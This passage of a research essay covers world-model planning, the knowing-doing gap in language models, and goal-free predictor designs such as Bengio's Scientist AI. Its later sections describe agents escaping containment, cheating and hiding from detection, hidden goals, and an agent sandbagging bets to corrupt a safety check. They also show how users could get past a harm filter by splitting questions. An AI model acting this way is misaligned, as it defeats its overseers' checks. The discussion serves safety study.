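A bad plan can get a good score because the model predicts the wrong result or because distance to the goal picture is a poor measure of how good a result is. Zhang and Li separated these causes by replacing the predicted result with a picture of what really happened and measuring its distance to the goal picture. Any regret that remains must come from the distance measure.

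| Task (JEPA-WM) | Regret with predicted results | Regret with real results |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| MetaWorld | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Nearly all the regret disappears on PointMaze, so prediction errors caused most of it there, but hardly any disappears on Push-T, so the system would choose badly among these plans even with a perfect predictor. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, the system has a faulty expectancy in the maze and a faulty value when it pushes the block. Zhang and Li also scored the real results against the goal of a different episode. The ranking then became no better than random on PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, which confirms that the distance depends on the goal.

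They also trained two new scorers, one for PointMaze and one for Push-T. Both ranked a fixed set of plans better than the original distance did, but neither raised the planner's success rate. A planner uses its score to search for plans as well as to choose the final one, so changing the scorer also changes which plans the planner finds.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested planning without prediction errors by using the simulator itself as the world model. The planner looked five steps ahead and scored each plan by how close the robot's hand and the objects came to the target. It succeeded in 92 per cent of trials when the target was five steps away. When the target was twenty steps away, success fell to 41 per cent, about the same as with a learned model (40 per cent). A five-step plan is too short to reach a target that far away, and the score can penalise necessary moves. A gripper may first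 have to move into position to grasp something, which can increase the distance.

This also explains why better prediction did not help much in their other tests. A predictor 81 times larger made more accurate predictions, but it had the same five-step lookahead and could not reliably rank actions for targets more than five steps away.

### Which improvements in prediction help

If some prediction errors matter and others don't, we should be able to tell in advance which improvements will lead to better choices. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) developed a measure for this in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* They remove as much error as they can from a model's predicted distances by adding a constant to all of them or by stretching or shrinking them all by the same factor, since neither correction changes which plan ranks first. They call the remaining error the decision-relevant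 residual.

In the block example, subtracting 4 cm from both of model A's predictions makes them perfect, so its residual is 0. No correction of this kind can reverse model B's ranking. The best one moves both of its predictions to about 2.5 cm, which leaves each wrong by 0.5 cm, the residual. Lu and colleagues proved that a wrong choice loses at most twice the residual, measured by the planner's own distance. For model B that limit is 1 cm, which is exactly what its choice loses.

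They then gave several world models some extra training, in 18 combinations of model, task and training method, and tested the models before and after on the same plans. They knew each plan's result from running it in the simulator. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases. On the first sets of plans, it fell by 23 per cent both for DINO-WM on Push-T and for LeWorldModel on a cube-moving task. On new sets of plans, DINO-WM closed 57 per cent of the gap between its original choices and the ones it would have made with perfect predictions. LeWorldModel closed 8 per cent, too little to distinguish from no change. The decision-relevant residual had fallen by 19 per cent in DINO-WM and 3 per cent in LeWorldModel.

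On the first set of cube plans, the extra training changed 80 per cent of LeWorldModel's choices, but only 13 per cent got better and 16 per cent got worse. Most of the error that the training removed had affected all the plans about equally, as model A's error did.

Scoring more plans does not solve the problem, because a flawed score is then more likely to overrate at least one of them. Lu and colleagues got better results by averaging the scores of three separately trained copies of a model, which cancels some of the errors the copies don't share. On Push-T, this raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 89.6 to 92.0 per cent. A single copy used to score three times as many plans had a success rate of 89.3 per cent.

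A model can even predict that some other action will come closer to a goal than the action that produced it. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) took recorded steps and treated each recorded result as the goal, so the recorded action was certain to achieve it. They found slightly different actions that the model predicted would come closer, but these led further from the goal when carried out in the simulator. Ordinary training never compares two actions from the same state, because a recording contains only the action taken. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for ranking a nearby alternative above the recorded action, and planning improved in every environment they tried. The largest gain was on a strict version of a two-room navigation task, where one model's success rate rose from 82.0 to 95.8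 per cent.

### Scoring a few good proposals

Choosing should be easier when a trained policy proposes only a few plausible actions. In Yuan and colleagues' kitchen tests, choosing at random among Cosmos Policy's 16 proposals succeeded 68.9 per cent of the time. Perfect choice would have raised that to 79.2 per cent.

None of the three scores tested on these proposals recovered any of the difference. Selecting by Cosmos Policy's prediction of the return gave a successful proposal in 32 of the 48 situations, or 66.7 per cent. Selecting by a vision-language model's judgement of progress from the predicted pictures gave the same result. Selecting by a simple measure of how similar the predicted picture was to the current one gave a successful proposal in 33 situations.

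In 42 of the situations, the choice made no difference because all 16 proposals succeeded or all of them failed. In the other six, fewer than one proposal in five worked. The predicted return and the vision-language model chose a successful proposal in none of these six, and picture similarity did so in one, as expected by chance. Six cases are too few to show that the scores are worthless. In a larger test with 64 situations, where the robot carried out all 32 actions of a proposal before replanning, random choice succeeded 50.2 per cent of the time, the predicted return 51.6 per cent and ideal choice 59.4 per cent. There may also have been little difference between proposals for a score to detect. In a separate set of decisions, the predicted pictures for different proposals differed by an average of only 0.6 per cent per pixel.

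Alrasheed and colleagues' world model did much better. It raised a robot policy's success from 65 to 77 per cent by choosing among the policy's proposals. On the seven tasks with room for improvement, it achieved 82 per cent of the gain from scoring the proposals with the simulator. An untrained model with the same targets and proposals did worse than the policy on its own, so the gain depended on the learned predictions. The method also raised success from 25 to 49 per cent on variants of familiar tasks. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero because none of the proposals was any good.

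As in the planning tests, the targets came from an expert's demonstration. They were only a few steps ahead. At that range, distance to the target is a good measure of progress, so the model did not have to learn what was valuable.

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a system learn its own values. They used ALFWorld, a text game where the player does household chores by typing commands, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, a language model proposed four commands, a world model predicted the game's reply to each, and a third network, the critic, estimated the chance of finishing the chore from there. The system used the command with the highest estimate.

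This player finished 66.4 per cent of its games. When it used whichever command the language model had proposed most often, it finished 56.9 per cent. When it used the game's real replies instead of the predicted ones, it finished 70.4 per cent, so the world model's mistakes lowered the rate by only 4 percentage points. The critic had learned from whether earlier attempts succeeded, not from how much the text changed, so it could learn that a brief confirmation that a mug is hot matters more than a long list of objects in a cupboard.

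When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of commands that differed in their chances of success, the critic ranked only 57 per cent of the pairs correctly. But it was right in 11 of the 12 pairs where one command led to success every time and the other never did. Its scores could therefore still be useful, because they were usually right when the choice mattered most.

They then used the same comparisons for training. With about the same amount of real play, the policy's success rate on ALFWorld rose to 87.5 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. On ScienceWorld, a harder game, it reached 52.9 per cent, compared with 39.3 per cent. Like Dreamer 4, the trained policy no longer uses the world model when it plays.

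### The knowing-doing gap in language models

A language model can generate an answer about which act is best before it acts, so we can compare its answer with its choice more directly than we can compare a rat's knowledge with its behaviour. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using Google's Gemma 2 in a game with several coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own unknown average, and the player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible.

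The upper confidence bound rule is a good strategy. Each button's score is its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player presses that button more. The player tries every button once, then always presses the one with the highest score. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them.

Over 64 games, the model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. When it did, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The 58 per cent figure is given as 64 per cent in the paper's introduction.) Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap, a term from earlier work on language models that play games.

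This is close to Blackburn's tortoise, which accepts that an act is best and doesn't do it, except that Gemma always does something. When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the rule. So it could use what it had learned about the buttons, but it tended not to press one it hadn't tried, even just after working out that it should.

When one button appeared many times in the record of past presses, the smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, pressed it again 96 per cent of the time, however small the rewards from that button had been. The 27-billion-parameter model did this only 14 per cent of the time. Watson thought that a rat likewise repeats a turn because it has made that turn most often. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the models' tendency comes from being trained to continue text, where repeating what came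 before is often a good guess.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the written reasoning and the button press together according to what the press earned. After this training, the smallest model tried about 12 per cent more of the buttons and copied the most frequent one less often. Its average result at noughts and crosses against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. They conclude that the training narrows the gap, although the models still explored too little. An extra reward for pressing an untried button helped considerably.

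*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a more direct comparison on a version of the game with three options. Qwen 2.5, a general model with 7 billion parameters, made the right choice 41.6 per cent of the time when its reasoning was right. For a model of the same size developed to read scientific papers, the figure was 50.3 per cent. But their reasoning was right in only 13.7 and 16.5 per cent of steps respectively, so these small models mostly failed before they reached the choice.

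Some researchers use "knowing-doing gap" for a different failure. In the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the term means that a model can write down a correct algorithm but makes mistakes following the steps. The survey's remedy is to have an ordinary program run the algorithm. That would also work for the buttons if the program pressed the button itself, but if it only reported the answer, Gemma could fail to act on it, as it failed to act on its own calculations.

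### Newer models that read correctly and act wrongly

Larger and newer models make fewer mistakes, but they still make this kind. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 17 fast systems, most of which choose from a list of options without writing reasoning, and OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1. The 19,663 test situations came from text games, customer service, web browsing and similar tasks. In each one, they asked the system to choose the next action and, separately, to answer factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying.

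GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 88.4 per cent of the situations, more than any of the fast systems. It had answered every factual question correctly in 85 per cent of the situations where it chose wrongly. For the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1, this share ranged from 73 to 85 per cent, and it tended to be higher in more accurate systems.

The 85 per cent figure partly reflects how often GPT-6.1 got all the facts right. It did so in 94 per cent of situations, so most of its errors were bound to fall there. It acted wrongly in about 10 per cent of the situations where it had the facts right, compared with about 30 per cent of those where it had at least one wrong. Knowing the facts therefore helped, but 10 per cent is still a substantial error rate for a system that has answered every question correctly. These errors don't appear to be random, because 14 of the fast systems all failed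 on the same 141 situations despite getting the facts right.

The questions may also have left out a fact that the choice depended on. Li and colleagues therefore generated new situations where the answers to the questions were enough to determine the right action. Some systems chose perfectly when given only a list of the facts, but did 20 to 45 percentage points worse when they had to both find the facts in a record of events and choose. A short program that applied the rule to the systems' own answers chose correctly at least 96 per cent of the time. These systems could therefore extract the information they needed, but did not reliably combine it to choose the right action.

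In the original situations, the systems often lacked something other than facts. For all but two systems, receiving the correct answers to the factual questions improved their choices by at most 7 points. On ALFWorld, telling a fast system called JEV its next subgoal improved its choices by 16 points, while no set of facts improved them by more than 5. Alrasheed and colleagues' robots also needed nearby subgoals more than better predictions. A subgoal, like a step in one of Miller, Galanter and Pribram's plans, specifies what to try to bring about next.

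*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the gap between belief and action inside gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid drawn in text, fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a certain direction and then walked into the wall.

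To measure the gap more generally, the researchers trained simple networks to read the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activity, and they used its moves to infer how much it valued each position. They defined the gap as the value of the best move, given those beliefs, minus the value of the move the model made. The average gap was 0.467 when they forced the model to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. However, the networks could identify the model's exact position 34.8 per cent of the time before it reasoned and 13.1 per cent afterwards. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

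The inferred values are a weak point in this measurement. They predicted only 29.2 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards. Guessing among the four possible moves would predict 25 per cent. Some of the apparent gap before reasoning may come from a poor estimate of the model's values.

Okcu and colleagues' experiments on the written reasoning don't depend on those estimates. They took the model's reasoning about one position and inserted it after a picture of another, where the model had made a different move. The model then gave a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that fitted the inserted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move for the pictured position. Adding one sentence that said the model's second choice was correct usually changed its move. When the researchers instead tried to steer the model by pushing its internal activity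 towards a particular move, they succeeded in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as when they pushed in a random direction.

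## Whether an AI can predict without choosing

Guthrie objected that, in Tolman's theory, a rat could know a maze perfectly and go nowhere. Some AI researchers want to build a system like that, with knowledge people can use but no goals of its own, because they fear that a very capable AI with goals might deceive people or resist shutdown. They see the gap between knowledge and action as a safety feature, as long as nothing closes it by accident.

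### Oracles and simulators

An early version of the idea is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and others have written about how to use one safely since at least 2012. They mostly imagined a superintelligent system confined so that it could affect the world only through its answers. Such an oracle may still have a goal, and it could pursue that goal by choosing its answers, since people act on what it tells them.

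"Simulators" (2022), an essay by a writer who uses the name janus, argues instead that a language model that has only learned to continue text is a simulator, not an agent. It can continue a story about a chess player who wants to win, or about one who wants to lose, without having either goal itself. But the model does write what its characters say and do, so a prompt that describes a character with a goal, plus software that carries out the character's decisions, is enough to produce goal-directed behaviour.

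### What the Scientist AI leaves out

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has led the most developed attempt to leave out more than this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces agency to three properties: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (what a system can do) and goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome over another). A chess program has a goal because it favours winning, while a program that estimates whether a photograph shows a cat has none, though it would acquire a preference of a sort if its designers gave double weight to mistakes on photographs of cats.

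The proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities. It considers many theories that could explain its data, gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well, and averages their predictions. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and the risk of harm from an action is 2 per cent under one and 40 per cent under the other. The Scientist AI reports 21 per cent. A system that had settled on the first theory would report 2 per cent, and might allow an action that a cautious person would stop.

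In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal into a formal safety case with two main conditions on how the predictor learns.

The first concerns the data, which record a text claiming that the Earth is flat as the fact that a certain person wrote it at a certain time. The predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that the predictor would then learn about the people who write such texts, even from a very large number of them, without necessarily treating the claim as true.

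The second condition, consequence invariance, is that training never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor learns only to fit a fixed set of data. This rules out the way MuZero and Dreamer 4 learn to choose, which depends on how good the results are.

The predictor may still forecast the results of actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a separate program proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the effects, and the surrounding software checks those estimates against fixed safety limits before allowing the installation.

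| System | Goal | What scores outcomes | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle in a box | possibly one of its own | possibly its own values | answer questions |
| Language model as simulator | only its characters' goals | nothing of its own | write the next words |
| Scientist AI's predictor | none | nothing | report a probability |
| Predictor used as a guardrail | a limit on harm, set by people | predicted harm | allow or block an act |

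The predictor therefore lacks both the goal and the scorer, and can only give a number. The last row includes the scorer again, but there it is part of ordinary software that people can read.

The safety case also limits how likely training is to go wrong:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors that fit the data about equally well, at any level of fit. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and his co-authors expect R to be tiny because a harmful plan would need many wrong answers that support one another. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly said that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of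 the space of predictors. C should be small because nothing in training favours them.

These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured either number, and the theorem assumes a limit on C instead of proving one. There is also no finished system to measure. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The research listed on LawZero's website does not include a trained Scientist AI, and the safety case specifies what relabelling the data must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

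### Supplying the missing chooser

Anyone with access to a good predictor could turn it into an agent with a short program:

1. List the available acts.
2. For each act, ask how likely the desired result is if someone performs it.
3. Carry out the act with the highest probability.
4. Add what happened to the next question, and repeat.

At the T-junction, the predictor might put the rat's chance of eating at 0.8 if it goes left and 0.1 if it goes right. The program compares the two chances and picks left. MacCorquodale and Meehl's calculation ends with the same comparison, and Ha and Schmidhuber's small controller shows that choosing can require little machinery.

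Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could do this, on purpose or by accident. LawZero proposes restricting the questions users can ask. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing questions about facts, but not about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a certain drug. A second copy of the system would refuse questions whose answers are likely to cause harm.

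The ban on questions about agents does not stop the program above, which asks only what follows from each act. For example, "How likely is this mixture to explode?" is a question about chemistry. The harm filter therefore has to detect a dangerous project even when the user spreads it over many innocent-looking questions. The 2026 safety case leaves deliberate misuse out of its scope, along with the safety of agents that people build around the predictor.

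A better reply is that people can then find the chooser. If a person writes the goal into a program, others can inspect the program, forbid it or switch it off, which they cannot easily do with a goal that a neural network has picked up in training. This advantage protects people from the predictor more than from one another.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Giving an answer is also an act, because people respond to it. Suppose a widely trusted predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail this week. If the forecast is 20 per cent or less, depositors stay calm and the real chance is 5 per cent. If it is 80 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw and the real chance is 95 per cent. Between those two forecasts, the real chance rises steadily.

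| Published forecast | Real chance of failure after publication |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% |

Each of three forecasts, 5, 50 or 95 per cent, would be correct once the predictor published it. The facts about the bank and its depositors do not determine which to publish, and whether the bank survives may depend on the choice.

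Rewarding accuracy makes the problem worse. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. For a correct forecast p, this averages p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at both 5 and 95 per cent. If a panic would make failure 99 per cent likely, a forecast of 99 per cent has an average error of only 0.0099. A predictor that learned from its results would therefore do best by ruining the bank, because a failed bank is easier to predict, even though it would have no wish to harm anyone.

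Consequence invariance removes this reward, since the predictor never learns from what its published forecasts cause. But it still has to produce some forecast. One solution, from earlier work on oracles, is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That question has a single answer, but the forecast may be wrong once people see it. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may be correct if nobody reads it, but publishing it can keep enough drivers at home to clear the road.

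The 2026 safety case takes another route. The predictor fills in the second column of the table, estimating what would happen if each forecast came out. The surrounding software then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = the predictor's estimate, given that the system publishes q

If there are several such forecasts, as with the bank, the software picks one using rules that people have written and checked, and these rules may favor the safer forecast. If there are none, it can publish the forecast that comes closest or publish nothing, though depositors who are used to seeing a forecast might be alarmed by its absence too.

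In the bank example, the software would presumably publish 5 per cent. That is a sensible choice, but it depends on a preference for banks that survive. The predictor needs no such preference because it only fills in the table, but a system that has to publish a forecast does. The method also needs reliable estimates of what would follow from forecasts that nobody has published, and Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem.

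### The pressure to sell agents

Even a safe predictor may have trouble finding buyers. In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that only inform people would lose out to ones that act, because having a person read and approve every step is slow and expensive. Agents should also become more capable, because they can choose what to study, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

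As Gwern expected, the market has moved toward agents. By early 2025 the leading companies were concentrating on them, as Bengio and colleagues complained at the time. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had tried to avoid detection. Such incidents have not brought back systems that only answer questions. Even chatbots that mostly answer questions learn to please their users, so LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* counts them among the systems trained to "care" about the effects of what they say.

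This shows what companies prefer to sell, but not that a pure predictor would know less, which was Gwern's other claim. The 2025 paper partly answers that claim. A Scientist AI could rate possible experiments by how much each would reduce its uncertainty, and people could carry out the best ones. But such a rating is a scorer that favors knowledge, and a laboratory that automated the remaining steps would have an agent that pursues knowledge. Bengio and his co-authors see this danger and want to exclude experiments that gain information by tampering with its source.

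LawZero largely assumes that agents will remain in use, and it hopes that companies will use the Scientist AI to check what their agents propose to do. This would give a predictor a commercial use, but an expensive one, because the 2025 paper requires the checker to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. A company in a hurry could save money by leaving the checker out.

### Predicting someone who chooses

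A model of the world has to include people and animals, which make choices. To predict which way a hungry rat will turn, the model may have to represent what the rat wants, what it could do, and how it would compare its options. Tolman did much the same when he imagined himself as a rat. A model that can represent all this contains something very like a decision-maker.

Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting an agent's choice is different from making one. The predictor may work through the rat's whole decision, but its output is a probability, such as "98 per cent likely to go left", rather than a movement. The way they prepare the data should help to keep predicting separate from choosing. When an author writes about wanting power, the predictor treats the wish as a fact about the author to be explained, whereas a language model that learns to continue the same text is trained to write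 like someone who wants power.

The machinery for modelling other agents' plans might begin to steer the predictor's own answers, and this is harder to rule out. The 2025 paper argues that a hidden goal would make a theory longer, and that the system heavily penalises long theories. Ten extra bits of description reduce a theory's initial weight by a factor of 1,024. But the penalty for a hidden goal may be smaller than this suggests, because a predictor that forecasts people well already needs a model of planning. A hidden goal could reuse that model and would need extra bits only to connect it to the answers.

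The 2026 argument relies on two checks rather than on counting bits. First, to do serious harm, a hidden planner would have to underestimate danger across many coordinated answers, and each error would make the predictor fit its data less well. Second, the system has to give written explanations, and the predictor checks them step by step, so any scheming stated openly in them should be visible. Bengio and his co-authors concede that the network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which could escape the second check.

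### Recovering a map from a policy

These objections all concern whether a good predictor might turn into an agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead proved, in *General agents contain world models*, that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must contain a predictor.

They make the following assumptions:

- **The world** has a finite number of states, and its rules never change. The agent sees the current state completely, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.
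- **The agent** is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action, without randomness. It need not plan or have a model.
- **The goals** are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and either-or combinations of these.
- **The agent is competent.** For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

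Let P be the real probability that an action in one state leads to a certain next state. Then the policy alone is enough to work out an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, so the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible. The error is at most 0.30 for an agent that can handle goals with 5 subgoals, 0.085 with 50, and 0.027 with 500. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore have an accurate model.

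The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets and watching which it takes. Suppose we want to know how often a certain arm of a maze has food, and the true rate is eight times in ten. We tell the agent to visit the arm ten times and say that it can succeed either by finding food at most r times or by finding it more than r times. If the two options require different first moves, the agent's first move shows which bet it prefers.

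| r | Chance of food at most r times | Chance of food more than r times | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | more than 7 |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | at most 8 |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | at most 9 |

The agent switches bets when r reaches 8, so the arm must have food about eight times in ten. The agent never reported this number and may be unable to. We can repeat the procedure for every action in every state to get the whole map.

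Richens and his co-authors tried a simpler version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the competence assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. They became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from even a perfect agent of this kind, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. The theorem also does not apply to a rat with one well-practised route, because that rat is competent at only one goal. An agent can also do well without learning about very rare events. The original proof covers only worlds that the agent sees completely. *General Agents Contain World Models,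 even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) sets out to remove this restriction.

### Whether map and chooser come apart

Richens and colleagues relate their result to two older ones. A map and a goal are enough to work out a policy, which is planning. A map and a policy are enough to infer the goal, at least roughly. Their result is that a policy and its goals are enough to infer the map. A map alone is compatible with any goal, and so with any policy, which is a more general form of Guthrie's complaint.

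A system can learn a map without learning to choose, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a good predictor must become an agent. But any system that learns to choose well among many distant goals must also acquire the information in a map, so Brooks's hope that robots could do without a model holds at best for robots with few or short-term goals.

The theorem shows that a capable agent's policy contains the map's information, but not where that information is or whether the agent uses it to plan. It therefore does not establish that the agent has separate parts for the map and for choosing. Someone could draw a street map by watching which way a taxi driver turns for each destination, but this would not show that the driver ever pictures the map. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the distinction between predicting the world and generating actions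 has become less clear in recent systems. A network that does both at once, like the hen's call in Millikan's account, may have no separate parts for predicting and choosing. Yet Gemma tends to work out the right button and press another, which shows that a single network can still identify the right action without choosing it.

This matters for anyone who wants a predictor without a chooser, because an engineer can't just remove the chooser from a trained agent if the two are mixed together. The design in the 2026 safety case therefore starts from an untrained network instead of an existing language model, and so gives up a great deal of knowledge that the language model already has. Richens and colleagues suggest recovering the map from a capable agent's behaviour and using it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. But their method relies on the agent trying to win every bet, and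 an agent that lost some on purpose could introduce errors into the map used to check it.
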